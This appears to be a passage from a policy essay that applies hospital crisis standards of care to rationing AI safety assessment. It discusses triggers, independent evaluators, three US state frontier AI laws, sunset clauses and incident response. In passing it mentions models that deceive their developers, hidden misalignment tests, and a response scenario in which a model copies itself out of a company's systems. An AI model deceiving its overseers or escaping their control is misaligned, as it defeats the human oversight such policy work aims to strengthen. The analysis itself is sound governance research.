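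The paper's argument about precedent is plausible, but its evidence is limited. The paper documents the use of poorly tested AI in war and shows that military and civilian standards influence each other, but it doesn't identify a civilian standard that military AI has weakened. It also dismisses many claims about dangerous AI capabilities as speculative, which is harder to accept after models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. The argument about precedent doesn't depend on that dismissal, since weak standards would matter more if the systems were powerful.

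Their own main example shows that standards need not fall in a race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. He thought technical experts should estimate the risks and let society decide which to accept.

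## What safeguards would a crisis standard for AI assessment need?

An emergency rule is more likely to end if someone has decided in advance who may invoke it, who applies it and what ends it. Medical crisis standards try to settle these questions through planning, a trigger, a legal declaration, separate triage officers, written reasons, appeals, regular reassessment and a return to normal care. Most of these safeguards have had little testing because US hospitals have rarely used their ventilator protocols. AI assessment has rough counterparts to only some of them.

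### Who can declare a crisis

Planning beforehand keeps staff from inventing rules under pressure, which the doctors at Memorial did when they sorted patients by do-not-resuscitate orders. Yet many hospitals wrote their allocation policies during the pandemic, with little chance to consult the public (Buhr, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Bolstering agreement with scarce resource allocation policy using education*). AI safety frameworks describe the tests developers intend to run, but not which to drop first when there isn't time for all of them.

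A trigger is the point at which staff must change how they work. It is meant to stop a hospital from lowering its standard too early or sliding into crisis care without noticing. During COVID-19, triggers often failed to do this, partly because some leaders were reluctant to declare a crisis. Even a measurable trigger helps little if nobody is required to respond to it.

For AI, the trigger could be low coverage, where coverage is the share of planned assessment work that evaluators can finish before a release. The team with 70 weeks for 130 weeks of work has 54% coverage. A standard might treat anything under, say, 80% as a crisis. But a developer can lower its own coverage by choosing an earlier release date, so before a crisis is declared, someone other than the developer should confirm that a reasonable delay would not fix the shortfall.

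In medicine, a state government declares when crisis standards apply, so a hospital can't excuse itself. Nobody has this role in AI, so each developer decides for itself whether an incomplete assessment is good enough. The closest candidate in state law is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee frontier developers and charge them for the cost. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. That regulator could also rule on whether a developer had a good reason to leave an assessment unfinished, but none of the three proposals is law.

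### Who ranks the threats, and who can object

A doctor at the bedside owes loyalty to one patient, so crisis protocols usually have a separate triage officer or team rank patients. The University of California's policy also hides patients' identities from the people who rank them, to reduce bias. Nobody knows how well this works in a real shortage.

The AI counterpart is an assessor who doesn't answer to the team that wants to release the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk staff. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In a September letter to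 the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary openness extends only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. Even evaluators with extensive access can't set priorities independently if the developer chooses which threats they examine.

Written reasons make rationing visible and let others find mistakes in it. For AI, this would mean a public list of threats that nobody assessed, with the reason for each omission, the person who decided, and a date to revisit it. No developer seems to publish a complete list of this kind. METR did something similar in its November study of AI research at Anthropic, which included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. But criminals could use a public list to learn which kinds of misuse nobody has tested, so the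 developer could give a regulator the details of those omissions and publish only a general description.

Hospitals have to keep appeals short, because a patient may die before a full hearing ends. New York's 2015 ventilator guideline therefore favored limiting appeals to procedural or technical errors and periodically reviewing past decisions. AI evaluators usually have more time, so they could also hear from people who think a threat they face is ranked too low. No such process appears to exist, and the nearest one is for employees. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system, with monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for directors, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

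Reassessment lets evaluators correct a ranking of threats when the facts change. But in triage, reassessing patients more often helps only if the criteria predict survival, and in simulation New York's rule for reallocating ventilators looked no better than a lottery. For an AI threat that evaluators skipped, a fixed schedule is probably less useful than a list of events that trigger reassessment, such as an incident, a better test or a much stronger model.

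### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

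| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
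| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

These laws supply part of a crisis standard. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a written justification within 30 days. This requirement might not cover a voluntary policy like Anthropic's, since the company meets its legal duties through separate documents. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would work well for threats that a developer skips in its assessment, but none of the three laws appears to require a list of them. The laws also do not seem to require a board to approve a risk report, which Anthropic's policy requires in some cases.

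Illinois goes furthest on outside review. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. However, the audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so an auditor could approve a developer that faithfully carried out a poor plan.

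Legislators in the other two states considered audits and left them out. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's law also included audits. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a federal discussion draft would license independent auditors, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

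Under these laws' definitions, a developer generally has to report an incident, even a theft of model weights, only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so it might not have qualified. Hospitals learn a lot from near misses, but these laws would not require AI developers to report many of theirs.

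The other gap is in which models the laws cover. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than that, as a forum user points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there thinks the strongest ones probably exceeded it. If so, the laws still cover Anthropic, but it might not have to publish risk summaries for many of its models. California's technology department must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

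### When temporary powers expire

Crisis care is supposed to end with a return to normal care, and it did after the mask shortage of 2020 because supplies had visibly recovered. When legislators can't count on such a visible end, they often write a sunset clause, which makes a power expire on a set date unless they renew it. No general count seems to exist of how often they renew these powers, but some prominent cases are discouraging.

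| Powers | Planned expiry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, 1974 | After six months | Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
| Sixteen surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act, 2001 | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020 |
| French counterterrorism powers, 2017 | End of 2020 | Parliament extended them, then made them permanent in 2021 |
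| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | After two years | Most of the temporary powers expired on time |

The House of Commons could have stopped the Coronavirus Act at any of three six-monthly reviews but approved it each time. The Act ended because it dealt with one disease, the worst danger had visibly passed, and ministers had little reason to ask for more time. The last two Patriot Act powers lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a new version.

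US national emergencies also expire unless renewed, but some have lasted for decades because the president can renew them alone. A sunset clause therefore seems to work best when the people who use a power can't renew it alone and others can tell whether the emergency is over. Even then, officials may write the power into ordinary law, as France did.

### Exit criteria for AI assessment

An exit criterion is a condition, set in advance, that ends the emergency. The history of sunset clauses suggests that someone other than the developer should judge whether the criterion has been met, and that the developer should face an inconvenient consequence if nobody acts. The three examples below use illustrative numbers.

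A crisis standard should set a deadline for assessing each skipped threat, because an open-ended exception would put no pressure on the developer to finish. For example, a developer that releases a model without testing it for hidden misalignment would have 90 days to complete the test. An outside body could extend this once. If the test still isn't done by the final deadline, the developer would have to stop using the model for AI research.

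**A return to adequate coverage.** The crisis ends when evaluators complete at least 90% of the planned work on two models in a row. An outside body has to set the list of threats, or the developer could reach 90% by shortening it. This criterion would also reveal a lasting shortage. If the 70-week team's capacity grew by 30% a year and its workload by 20%, the team would need more than six years to reach 90%. A standard could therefore limit the crisis to one year, after which the developer must slow its releases to match evaluators' capacity.

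*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. If a team's test catches a tenth of misaligned models, the milestone might be a test that catches half of the models an outside group has deliberately misaligned. Until the team reached it, the backlog would grow more slowly because the developer would not be adding stronger models.

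Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become more dangerous while its loss stayed the same. The milestone test also has a weakness, because it may catch models made misaligned on purpose but miss ones that became misaligned by accident.

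### Public consent

People are more likely to accept rationing if they understand the rules beforehand. Buhr and colleagues tested this with the University of California's policy for scarce treatments. In 2020, they recruited adults online and asked them how hospitals should allocate life support, then asked again about ten weeks later. Before the second survey, some of the Californians, chosen at random, watched a six-minute animation that explained the policy and its ethical principles. The researchers scored agreement by how closely each person's answers matched the policy.

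Agreement started at about 78% in both groups of Californians. It rose by 5.2 percentage points more among the 276 who saw the video than among the 302 who did not (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 6.6), or roughly a quarter of the remaining disagreement. The gain was largest for the policy's exemptions, at 7.3 points. Agreement on social factors such as age, already above 90%, did not change significantly. Conservatives' agreement barely changed on average (−0.2 points), but the sample included so few of them that the true effect could have been a gain or loss of more than 5 points.

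The result is encouraging but limited. The researchers decided to study agreement only after the trial had begun. Fewer than half of those who enrolled completed the second survey, and the people analyzed were mostly White, female, liberal and college-educated. Participants also answered right after watching, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week.

Consent also requires giving people a chance to change the rules, not just agree with them. The score measured whether people moved toward an existing policy, and a good video might raise agreement with a bad policy too. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial on AI assessment. A developer or regulator that tried one could ask people which threats they would skip, then explain its own ranking and publish any changes it made in response.

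### Responding to an incident

Several proposals for AI emergencies instead address what to do once prevention has failed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies underinvest in preparing for this because they bear the costs while the benefits are spread across society. He proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

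China has gone further in treating AI as a matter for emergency services. Its 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Official guidance divides the work into four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding, and rebuilding afterward. Zhang and colleagues think the first two phases are underdeveloped for catastrophic risks, and recommend that China require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards.

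Evaluators ration assessment in those early phases, choosing where to look before anything has visibly gone wrong, and they may never find out what they missed. Responders already know that something is wrong and have to contain it within hours, often with other organizations. They can usually tell whether they have succeeded. A priority index is of little use to responders, and a registry of response plans doesn't help evaluators decide which test to skip.

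Incident response competes with other assessments for people. If a company moves its evaluators onto a serious incident for three weeks, its other assessments will fall behind. Such an incident is the closest AI equivalent of a sudden surge of patients, because it is unscheduled and has a natural end. A crisis standard is also easiest to justify in this case, provided that the company didn't cause the incident through its own carelessness and that it postpones any release the evaluators were working on.

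### Does writing it down make it respectable?

The main objection to a written crisis standard is that it would make poor assessment look like good practice. A developer that skipped half its tests could say it had followed the crisis procedure, whereas today it has no official standard to cite. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes a similar complaint about a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated. He argues that the law might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and could discourage Congress from passing anything stronger.

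Defenders of a crisis standard can reply that developers and evaluators already ration assessment, and that rationing without rules is worse. Researchers could find the faults in SOFA-based triage rules because states had written them down, but nobody outside OpenAI could object to the missing sycophancy test before the launch.

The reply is convincing about disclosure but doesn't justify letting a developer release a model. A governor's declaration protects hospital staff because patients will arrive whatever anyone decides, but a model reaches the public only if its developer releases it. A crisis standard for AI should therefore govern the order in which evaluators work and how they record what they left out. It should not give the developer permission to release the model or protection from liability if a skipped threat turns out to be real.

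Some developers would still use the standard as an excuse to do less assessment. Outsiders could check for this by counting the unassessed threats on the public list for each new model. If the number kept rising, the critics would have good evidence that the crisis standard had become the normal one.
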